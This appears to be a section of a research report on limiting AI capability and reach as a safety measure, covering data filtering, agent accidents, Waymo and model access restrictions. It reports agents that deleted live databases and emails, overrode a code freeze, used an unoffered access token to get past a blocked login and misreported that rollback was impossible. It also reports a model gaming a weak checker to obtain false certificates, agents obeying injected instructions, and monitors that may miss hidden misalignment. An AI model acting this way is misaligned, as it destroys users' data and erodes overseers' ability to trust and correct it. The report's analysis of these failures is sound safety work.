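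*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of filtering. It focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Refusals offer little protection in these models because users can usually retrain the model not to refuse. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons.

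Their filter has two stages. The first passes any document containing fewer than two terms from a blocklist. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage. The rest go to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which determines which ones to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the language model.

They also tried a stricter version that removed every document the blocklist flagged. This removed 9.36% of documents from the final phase of training, compared with 4.96% when the classifier made the final decision on flagged documents. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of them, which gives an idea of how much harmless material a crude filter discards.

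The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is fairly harmless in itself but overlaps with dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from chance, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no noticeable loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

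The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods.

One of those methods, circuit breaking, is a form of unlearning. It trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text and leave other activity alone. Before tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company might do for innocent reasons. The knowledge had apparently remained in the model, whereas the filtered models had never learned it.

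Filtering has a different weakness, because the filtered models could still answer correctly when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test.

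The protection is modest in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run 10,000 steps could probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the data and test they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create. Their models were also small, were not trained as assistants, and were deliberately not competitive with others of their size. The results are good evidence that filtering can remove factual knowledge, but weaker evidence of how it would affect a leading model.

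### When a model needs to know about a hazard

Filtering works less well on toxic language. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data made models less likely to produce it but worse at recognising it. A moderation tool built on such a model could let more abuse through.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small models with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Models that had seen more of it represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal activity. This made it easier to steer them away from toxic output after training, with less damage to their other abilities. The exposure helped only when followed by this steering.

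O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results differ from theirs because toxicity is a tendency rather than a kind of knowledge, as biology is. A model can produce abusive text without any precise knowledge, and it can learn to do so from many sources. The details of modifying a virus appear in relatively few documents, so removing those documents removes the ability. Their hypothesis fits the evidence so far.

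Whether filtering makes a model safer depends partly on where the danger comes from. Filtering protects people when someone would need the missing information from the model to cause harm, but it prevents the model from warning users about hazards already present in their situation.

| Request | Effect if the model knows nothing about the hazard |
|---|---|
| How to make a virus spread more easily | The model cannot supply the missing steps |
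| Whether to mix bleach with another cleaner | The model cannot warn that the mixture may release toxic gas |
| Code for a login page | The model may leave a security hole that it cannot recognise |
| Whether a message contains a coded threat | The model may tell a moderator that the message is harmless |

Recognising a hazard usually takes much less detail than creating one. A single sentence can warn someone not to mix bleach with ammonia, while making a biological weapon takes many precise steps. The best filter would keep the warnings and remove the procedures. That is difficult when both appear in the same document, and they cannot be separated with a blocklist of terms.

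Developers can also put the two kinds of knowledge in different systems. The classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues learned to recognise hazardous documents so that they could be kept out of the main model's training data. A company that runs its own model could use a similar classifier to screen requests. It could also give approved researchers access to a database of the removed material, since a filtered model can still use documents it is given. A company that releases its model's weights loses this control, because users can remove the screening and supply their own documents.

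### Where overconfidence comes from

A filtered model can still be dangerous if it makes up answers about topics removed from its training data. A laboratory technician might ask how to disinfect a bench after a spill and get a confident, invented answer. The biology tests that O'Brien and colleagues ran do not measure how likely this is, because they scored whether the models could identify right answers and gave no credit for declining to answer. An imperfect filter could make such errors more likely. If a fact appears 50 times in the training data and the filter removes 49 of those appearances, the model sees the fact only once, and Kalai and colleagues associate such facts with hallucination.

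The definition that Artificial Analysis uses helps to separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of rewards for guessing:

share of questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

The share of questions a model cannot answer correctly mostly reflects what it knows, while how often it guesses on those questions mostly reflects what its developers rewarded. Claude Fable 5.2 could not correctly answer 21% of questions and guessed on 57% of those, so it answered 12% of all questions wrongly. A smaller model with 40% accuracy and the same guessing rate would answer 34% wrongly. To match the 12% rate, it would have to guess on only 20% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

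A model's tendency to guess is not fully separate from its ability. A model that stops guessing loses the answers it would have guessed correctly, so its accuracy falls a little. It also needs some skill to recognise which of its half-known facts are unreliable, and Kadavath's results suggest that larger models were once better at this. But current models differ far more in how often they guess than in ability, and the weakest are among the most cautious. Overconfidence therefore seems to come mainly from training incentives, though low capability gives a model more occasions to be overconfident.

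A developer who replaces a strong model with a weaker one should train the weaker model to decline more questions, and check that it declines the ones it would otherwise get wrong.

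## Agents with weak skills and broad permissions

A chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until someone acts on it. An agent acts on its own answers, so the harm from an error depends heavily on what the agent has permission to change.

### The agent loop

The program that runs an agent gives a language model a task, some rules and a list of tools. The model plans a step and writes a command, and the program runs the command and returns the result. The model uses the result to check whether the step worked, then chooses the next one. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on steps or spending.

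The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the program may replace earlier text with a summary, a process called compaction.

A small chance of error at each step compounds over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability r and errors are independent, an n-step task finishes without error with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
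|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Checking its work can help an agent as much as skill. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors leaves as many errors as one that gets 0.1% wrong and repairs none. But real errors are not independent. An agent that misunderstands the task at step 3 may base the next 97 steps on that misunderstanding.

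The same arithmetic suggests that weakening an agent guards against long harmful plans much better than short ones. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would complete a 30-step attack on a company's network only about 4% of the time. But it would get a single command right 90% of the time, and one command can be enough to delete a database. Weakening an agent also makes it much less likely to finish long useful tasks.

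### Three agents that deleted too much

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze meant to prevent changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

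The agent said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. A model's account of its behaviour is weak evidence, but if this one is roughly right, the agent lacked the skill to interpret an empty result. It also gave wrong information about how to undo the damage. The agent could do this damage because it had write access to the live database while doing development work, and the freeze did not block its commands.

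In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. She later explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started clearing out the inbox. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to her computer to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

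The skill the agent lacked was memory. It also had permission to delete mail without confirmation, so Yue's only safeguard was a sentence in the agent's context window. Compaction would not have removed a setting that limited the agent to read-only access.

In April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when a login problem stopped it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, apparently assuming that this would affect only the test copy.

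PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave access to everything in PocketOS's account. The agent lacked the skill to work out what its command would affect. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, so the problem was not caused by PocketOS choosing a cheap model.

### Whether misalignment explains the accidents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and take initiative its user would not approve of. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in the material it reads. Or it may be misaligned, which Anthropic defines here as pursuing a goal of its own.

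The PocketOS agent was overeager in using a credential nobody had offered it, and mistaken in its guess about the volume. It later quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. To apply that rule to a database, the agent had to understand the rule's purpose, which is partly a matter of skill. But it had also looked for a way around an obstacle when it could have asked the user.

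The Replit agent had been told about the freeze, so not knowing about it does not explain why the agent went ahead. Yue's agent is the clearest competence failure, since it had followed the same kind of instruction on the test inbox. But compaction does not explain why it did not act on her later messages. It may have disregarded them, or the program may not have passed them to the model in time.

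None of the three agents showed signs of a goal unrelated to its task. Whether overeagerness counts as misalignment depends on the definition. Anthropic counted recklessness in pursuit of a task as misalignment in its later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents. By that broader definition, misalignment partly explains the PocketOS deletion and probably the Replit one, and more skill alone might not have prevented either.

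### Instructions hidden in documents

Agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of these, and the agent may obey it as if it came from the user. This is misuse, but it exploits a competence failure, because the agent has not worked out whose instructions it should follow.

Smaller models are sometimes easier to mislead. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that hidden instructions from real web pages worked 4.2% of the time on small models and 1.2% of the time on large ones. The rate for small models rose to 8% when they received the page as plain text. Some low rates on other page formats were misleading because the model had failed before producing a usable answer.

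Other tests show no consistent effect of size. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, gave 19 models realistic computer tasks with hidden instructions along the way. On average, the instructions influenced the models' actions in 19.6% of runs, but the rates varied within model families:

| Family | Smaller model misled | Larger model misled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 29.9% (3 billion parameters) | 22.0% (8 billion) |
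| Gemma 3 | 18.7% (12 billion) | 13.8% (27 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.9% (14 billion) | 25.7% (32 billion) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (GPT-5-Nano) | 26.3% (GPT-5) |

GPT-5 completed the user's request in 94.3% of attacked runs, but it often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out too, so its skill helped the attacker as well. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) also found no steady trend in attack success with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models that handled ordinary tasks well, attacks succeeded 47% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 42.5% at 14 billion, although the larger model ran in a compressed form.

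Training seems to matter more than size for resisting prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) draws this conclusion from a large public competition, although the more capable Claude models resisted slightly better than the smaller ones. Recent frontier models also differ greatly. In a test that Anthropic commissioned and describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), attacks succeeded against its latest models 0.09% of the time on average without extra safeguards, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time. An outside firm ran the test, but Anthropic chose to publish the results in an announcement promoting its own product.

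A developer therefore cannot assume that a smaller model will be either safer or easier to deceive. An agent's instructions can also greatly affect how often attacks succeed. On a set of especially successful attacks, Nguyen and colleagues cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by explicitly warning models about hidden instructions, though one model became noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks.

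### Capability as a magnifier

Sometimes the user is the one asking for harm. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, using simulated tools. The harmful tasks varied in length and in how well they concealed their purpose. Besides counting refusals, the researchers measured how far each agent got:

harm score = harmful steps carried out ÷ harmful steps in the task

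An agent that carries out three of four harmful steps scores 0.75. These are the results for five of the models when they had to choose their own tools:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 0.79 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that capability magnifies a model's existing safety profile, and they consider high capability with fragile safeguards the most dangerous combination. The two Qwen3-235B models were the most capable in the test. One usually refused harmful work, while the other usually carried it out and had the skill to do so reliably.

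The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from that one pair of models. The much smaller Qwen3-32B had the worst harm score, mainly because it hardly ever refused. Its lack of skill did not make it safe, at least with simulated tools and tasks of this length.

Some agents refused more often on the longest tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the tasks exceeding the agents' planning ability, which made failures look like refusals. If they are right, this apparent safety would disappear once a developer improved the agents' planning. GPT-5 had more durable protection, since about three-quarters of its refusals came after it had started work and seen where the task was leading.

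### A checker the model cannot overrule

Developers can also prevent a model from certifying its own work. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026), a language model proposed designs, such as an electrical filter or a strand of DNA, and an ordinary program calculated whether they satisfied the relevant equations. Only the program could certify a design. If it rejected one, it reported the fault and the model could try again.

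A weak version of this checker had a loophole. In one task, the model was asked to verify that two orbiting objects with masses of 36 and 29 suns had a chirp mass, a quantity calculated from both masses, of 50. The true value is 28.1. Because the weak checker accepted whatever masses the model submitted, the model could get a certificate by submitting a different pair whose chirp mass was 50. On three tasks of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash got false certificates in 10 of 15 trials. Vyas and Stoev then built a strict checker that took the masses from the task itself, so the model could not change them.

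They also tested models on 50 possible designs and 25 impossible ones from five fields:

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible designs certified | 44 of 50 | 33 of 50 | Not tested |
| False certificates, weak checker | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| False certificates, strict checker | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | Not tested |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, obtained no false certificates because it stalled on all 25 tasks without reaching a verdict. Vyas and Stoev ran this model only with the weak checker, so the strict checker played no part in this result. A somewhat better model could have finished the tasks and used the loophole, as the two larger models did.

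The results from the larger models best support limiting what a model is allowed to do instead of how skilled it is. Llama 3.3 70B completed fewer designs than Gemini, but neither could obtain a false certificate from the strict checker. Limiting skill prevents false certificates only if it makes the model too weak to finish the task, which also prevents useful work. The strict checker blocks the harmful result regardless of the model's skill or goal. Checking also made Gemini more useful, since without any checker it produced valid designs for only 26 of the 50 possible tasks.

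Vyas and Stoev saw no false certificates in 80 trials with the strict checker, but that result alone is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The design is better evidence, because it gives the model no way to write the value under test. Still, a certificate is only as reliable as the equations it is based on, and most agent tasks, such as deciding which emails Yue would have wanted to keep, have no such equations.

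### Approval prompts

When no program can check an action, a person can approve it first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with research on vigilance. An automated check, in which another model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

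Testers rejected only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so adding their judgement to the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to just 943. However, they were working in a mock environment, and people might be more careful with their own code.

Frequent requests for approval also encourage people to remove the limit. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval.

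In an earlier test by Anthropic, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, such as "Clean up the PR", as authorisation for the action. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code.) Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

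### Making errors reversible

An agent that can undo its errors needs less supervision. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in one of every 2,000 tasks, and each deletion does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.5 units per task. If the company can restore 95% of the deleted material, and each restoration involves only 20 units of harm, the expected harm falls to about 0.035 units per task. To achieve the same reduction through skill alone, the agent would have to make about one-fourteenth as many of these errors.

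Railway had a 48-hour delay before deletions on its website became final, but the PocketOS agent sent its command through a different interface, where deletion was immediate. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company has since extended the delay to that interface. Railway also offers staged changes, which let a user review a batch of changes before any take effect.

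A separate test environment helps only if an agent cannot get from it to the live one. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the token let the agent act outside it. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a single project or environment were available, but conceded that Railway had not made that option obvious.

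Backups need to be out of the agent's reach too. In November 2026, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Claude had also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service. At PocketOS, the backups at first seemed to have vanished along with the database, and the most recent copy Crane could then restore was three months old.

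Three days after the deletion, Tom's Hardware confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. By then, rental firms had spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they could not see, while Crane pieced the records together from payments and emails. Some errors, such as sending a payment or publishing a password, cannot be reversed. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve leaks of code or secrets, so a user who wants to send that material has to run the command personally or leave the automatic mode.

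## Limits that reduce risk

The best protection against irreversible harm may be to keep an AI system out of situations where it could cause such harm. Backups can restore a deleted database, but nobody can undo a fatal crash or recall a released computer virus.

### High skill in a narrow domain

Waymo lets its cars drive without a person at the wheel only in areas it has mapped and tested. Inside those areas, the cars mostly make their own decisions about steering, braking and route.

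Waymo has compared the number of crashes its cars had over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with the number expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The cars drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
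| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, which account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these figures do not show how often its cars were hit from behind.

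To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo used police records and mileage data from the same counties. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. Since police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, Waymo also raised the human rate for injuries of any kind. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo did not adjust the rate for serious crashes.

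Three serious crashes is a small number, and chance could have made it lower or higher, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

This is Waymo's analysis of its own product, but the crash reports are public and the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, thought the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions. Waymo (2026) published her comment with an earlier version of the figures.

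The choice of comparison is more open to criticism, because the human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with include drunk and distracted people, and many of them drive old cars. Koopman and Widen object that a new fleet may look safe just because its cars are new. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly answered this by comparing the fleet with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The record therefore does not show whether Waymo's cars match a competent human driver, which is the standard in the UN rules.

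The results also apply only where Waymo drives. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the analysis covers only surface streets. But the evidence is good partly because the domain is narrow. Waymo can compare its cars with people driving on the same kinds of road in the same county, which would be much harder for a car that could go anywhere.

### The freeway bar

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from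 state freeways* (2026), the DMV called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to the public and pointed to similar incidents on 18 May.

Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, the second time in 2026 that it had halted freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas.

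The restriction is consistent with Waymo's crash record, which excludes freeways. The DMV could not have waited for an equally good freeway record, because serious crashes are rare (about one in every five million miles for human drivers on surface streets) and a car might have hit a road worker before enough miles accumulated. Koopman's proposal for separate minimum standards suits this case well, because construction workers are an identifiable group who could face more danger even while total injuries fall.

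The DMV had tried milder measures first, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the incursions continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The ban will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, but its cars can still use ordinary streets. Some passengers will travel more slowly, and others will probably choose a human driver who can take the freeway. Without crash figures for Waymo's freeway driving, nobody can say whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes.

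### Restricting access to a model that can hack

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

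Most people who ask a model about security flaws want to fix them, but one successful attack on a hospital network or power grid could do more harm than thousands of ordinary requests do good. A limit passes the break-even test most easily in this situation.

But the skill that helps an attacker also helps a defender. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A software team without access to such a model will miss flaws it could have repaired.

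Whether the restriction hurts that team depends on how long attackers also lack the strong model. Suppose a product has 100 flaws that a strong model could find. A team with the strong model fixes 15 a month, and a team with an older model fixes 5. After six months, everyone gets a comparable model, including attackers. The table shows flaw-months, each of which is one flaw that attackers can find for one month.

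| Situation | Exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the strong model immediately | 333 |
| Attackers wait six months, team has early access | 3 |
| Attackers wait six months, team has no early access | 163 |
| Attackers do not wait, team has no early access | 673 |

If the restriction keeps attackers out, even the excluded team is better off, because it has fixed 30 flaws before anyone can exploit them. If attackers steal the model or get a similar one elsewhere, the excluded team is about twice as exposed as it would be under an open release. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the frontier, so such a head start is realistic but short.

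After about two months, Anthropic replaced its own restriction with a different kind of limit. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Fable's full skill is still available for most work. The safeguards mainly hinder people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, such as a security engineer who writes an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Determined attackers may also find ways around the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can consistently circumvent safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities.

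Anthropic's safeguard on requests about building frontier AI was invisible until the company changed it. According to the Fable 5 model card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), Anthropic would weaken Fable's own answers to these requests, for example by modifying the prompt, rather than pass the requests to another model.

Ready, a software developer, had trained his own ranking model for a small travel app. He objected that if Claude gave him a bad answer, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden limit had taken effect. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of developers. But a hidden limit also gives some of the other developers a reason to doubt answers that haven't been weakened. Making the limit visible removes that reason for doubt, though malicious users can then see which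 requests to rephrase.

### Misalignment that nobody can measure well

A developer can use past attempts to estimate how often people will misuse a model. Misalignment is harder to estimate, because a model with a dangerous aim might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. But if the model is too weak to carry out a catastrophic plan, its aims matter much less.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this argument. It first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage.

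Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and that its methods might not detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

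A simple formula shows why their verdict supports capability limits:

chance of catastrophe = chance of a dangerous aim × chance the model can act on it × chance nobody stops it

Suppose evaluators can establish only that the first figure is below 20% and the third below 50%. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to carry out the plan, the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. They can set this bound while knowing very little about the model's aims. If a later model has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to carry out the plan, the bound rises to 1 in 100, even though its aims and the safeguards are no worse.

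Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The models were also about as capable as Anthropic could make them at the time, so nobody had weakened them for safety. A developer who wants to get the same protection deliberately has to refrain from training or using a stronger model.

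METR's other reviews show how quickly this protection can lapse. In May, METR (2026) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research and development in some important field. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence indicated that the model could not do the work.

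A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement on several kinds of evidence because the tests were no longer hard enough to prove it.

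In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities were also getting harder to measure.

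The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises another METR finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. A safety margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last about six months at double the pace, and four months at triple. It might also vanish without warning, because a model's abilities could change suddenly with scale, as Anthropic acknowledges.

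### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio and colleagues, distinguishes three properties of powerful AI: autonomy (how far a system acts without people), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do), and intelligence (how well it does them). A system that is high in all three is the hardest to control, so limiting even one may help.

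| Case | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | High | Limited to driving in approved places | High at driving |
| Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited |
| Fable 5 with routing | Not limited | Full skill limited to permitted subjects | Lower on flagged requests |
| Models in METR's October review | Not limited | Broad | Too low for the feared harm |

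The division leaves out limits on who can use a model. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, but did not make the model less capable for them. This protects against misuse by outsiders, but not against a misaligned model inside one of those organisations.

Limits on reach don't fit the division perfectly either. An agent with a $50 spending cap can be fully autonomous, general and intelligent, but it can lose only $50. Requiring a person's approval clearly reduces autonomy, while removing knowledge of pathogens, for example by filtering a model's training data, mainly reduces generality.

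### Conditions for a useful limit

The more successful of these limits have a tested fallback. Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles on ordinary streets before California restricted them to those streets, and Anthropic had already released the model that answers Fable's flagged requests. If an AI system is too weak to run a research project, people can keep running the project as before. Uber had much less reason to trust its fallback in Tempe, and the remote staff who helped Waymo's cars had never dealt with a blackout on that scale.

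A limit is also more likely to reduce risk when the worst harm is concentrated in a few rare cases, because it can target those cases and leave the rest alone. For example, few requests to a language model could help someone attack a power grid. Until a developer can identify the dangerous cases reliably, a broader limit may be justified. California barred Waymo from all freeways because its cars kept entering a small number of work zones.

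The limit must also preserve the skill that prevents harm. Keeping a Waymo car off the freeway does not slow its braking on a city street, whereas Uber's one-second delay took effect only in emergencies, when the car most needed to brake. Routing falls in between because it leaves most programmers unaffected but still limits some defenders. Anthropic could limit fewer of them by giving defenders it has vetted the stronger model, as it did in Project Glasswing.

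## What the rules require of machines and people

When a limit makes a machine stop or hand over control, someone has to take its place. The law often determines who that is and who is responsible for the result. Many rules for vehicles, weapons and medicine describe a person's duties in some detail but are vague about how capable the machine must be.

### Vehicles

The engineering society SAE International divides driving automation into six levels. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, explains that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, uses them to describe the roles of driver and machine:

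| Level | What the machine does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns or briefly intervenes | Drive |
| 1 | Helps with one part of driving, such as speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 | Helps with several parts at once | Watch the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks or fails |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions or places | Nothing while the system is driving |
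| 5 | Drives everywhere | Nothing |

The levels describe how duties are divided, not how well the system performs them. A carmaker sets the level by deciding what the system is meant to do, so a car does not have to pass a test to count as Level 2. A Level 2 car might brake for a stopped truck more reliably than a Level 4 shuttle that never exceeds 25 mph.

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver is responsible for safe driving at all times. The NTSB assigned responsibility this way in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, naming the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and Ford's design as a contributing factor.

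In 2024, NHTSA set a minimum performance standard for automatic emergency braking. By September 2029, nearly all new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds must warn the driver and brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, in daylight and in the dark. They must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead only at speeds up to 62 mph. Both Fords in the BlueCruise crashes were travelling at speeds where the rule would require braking.

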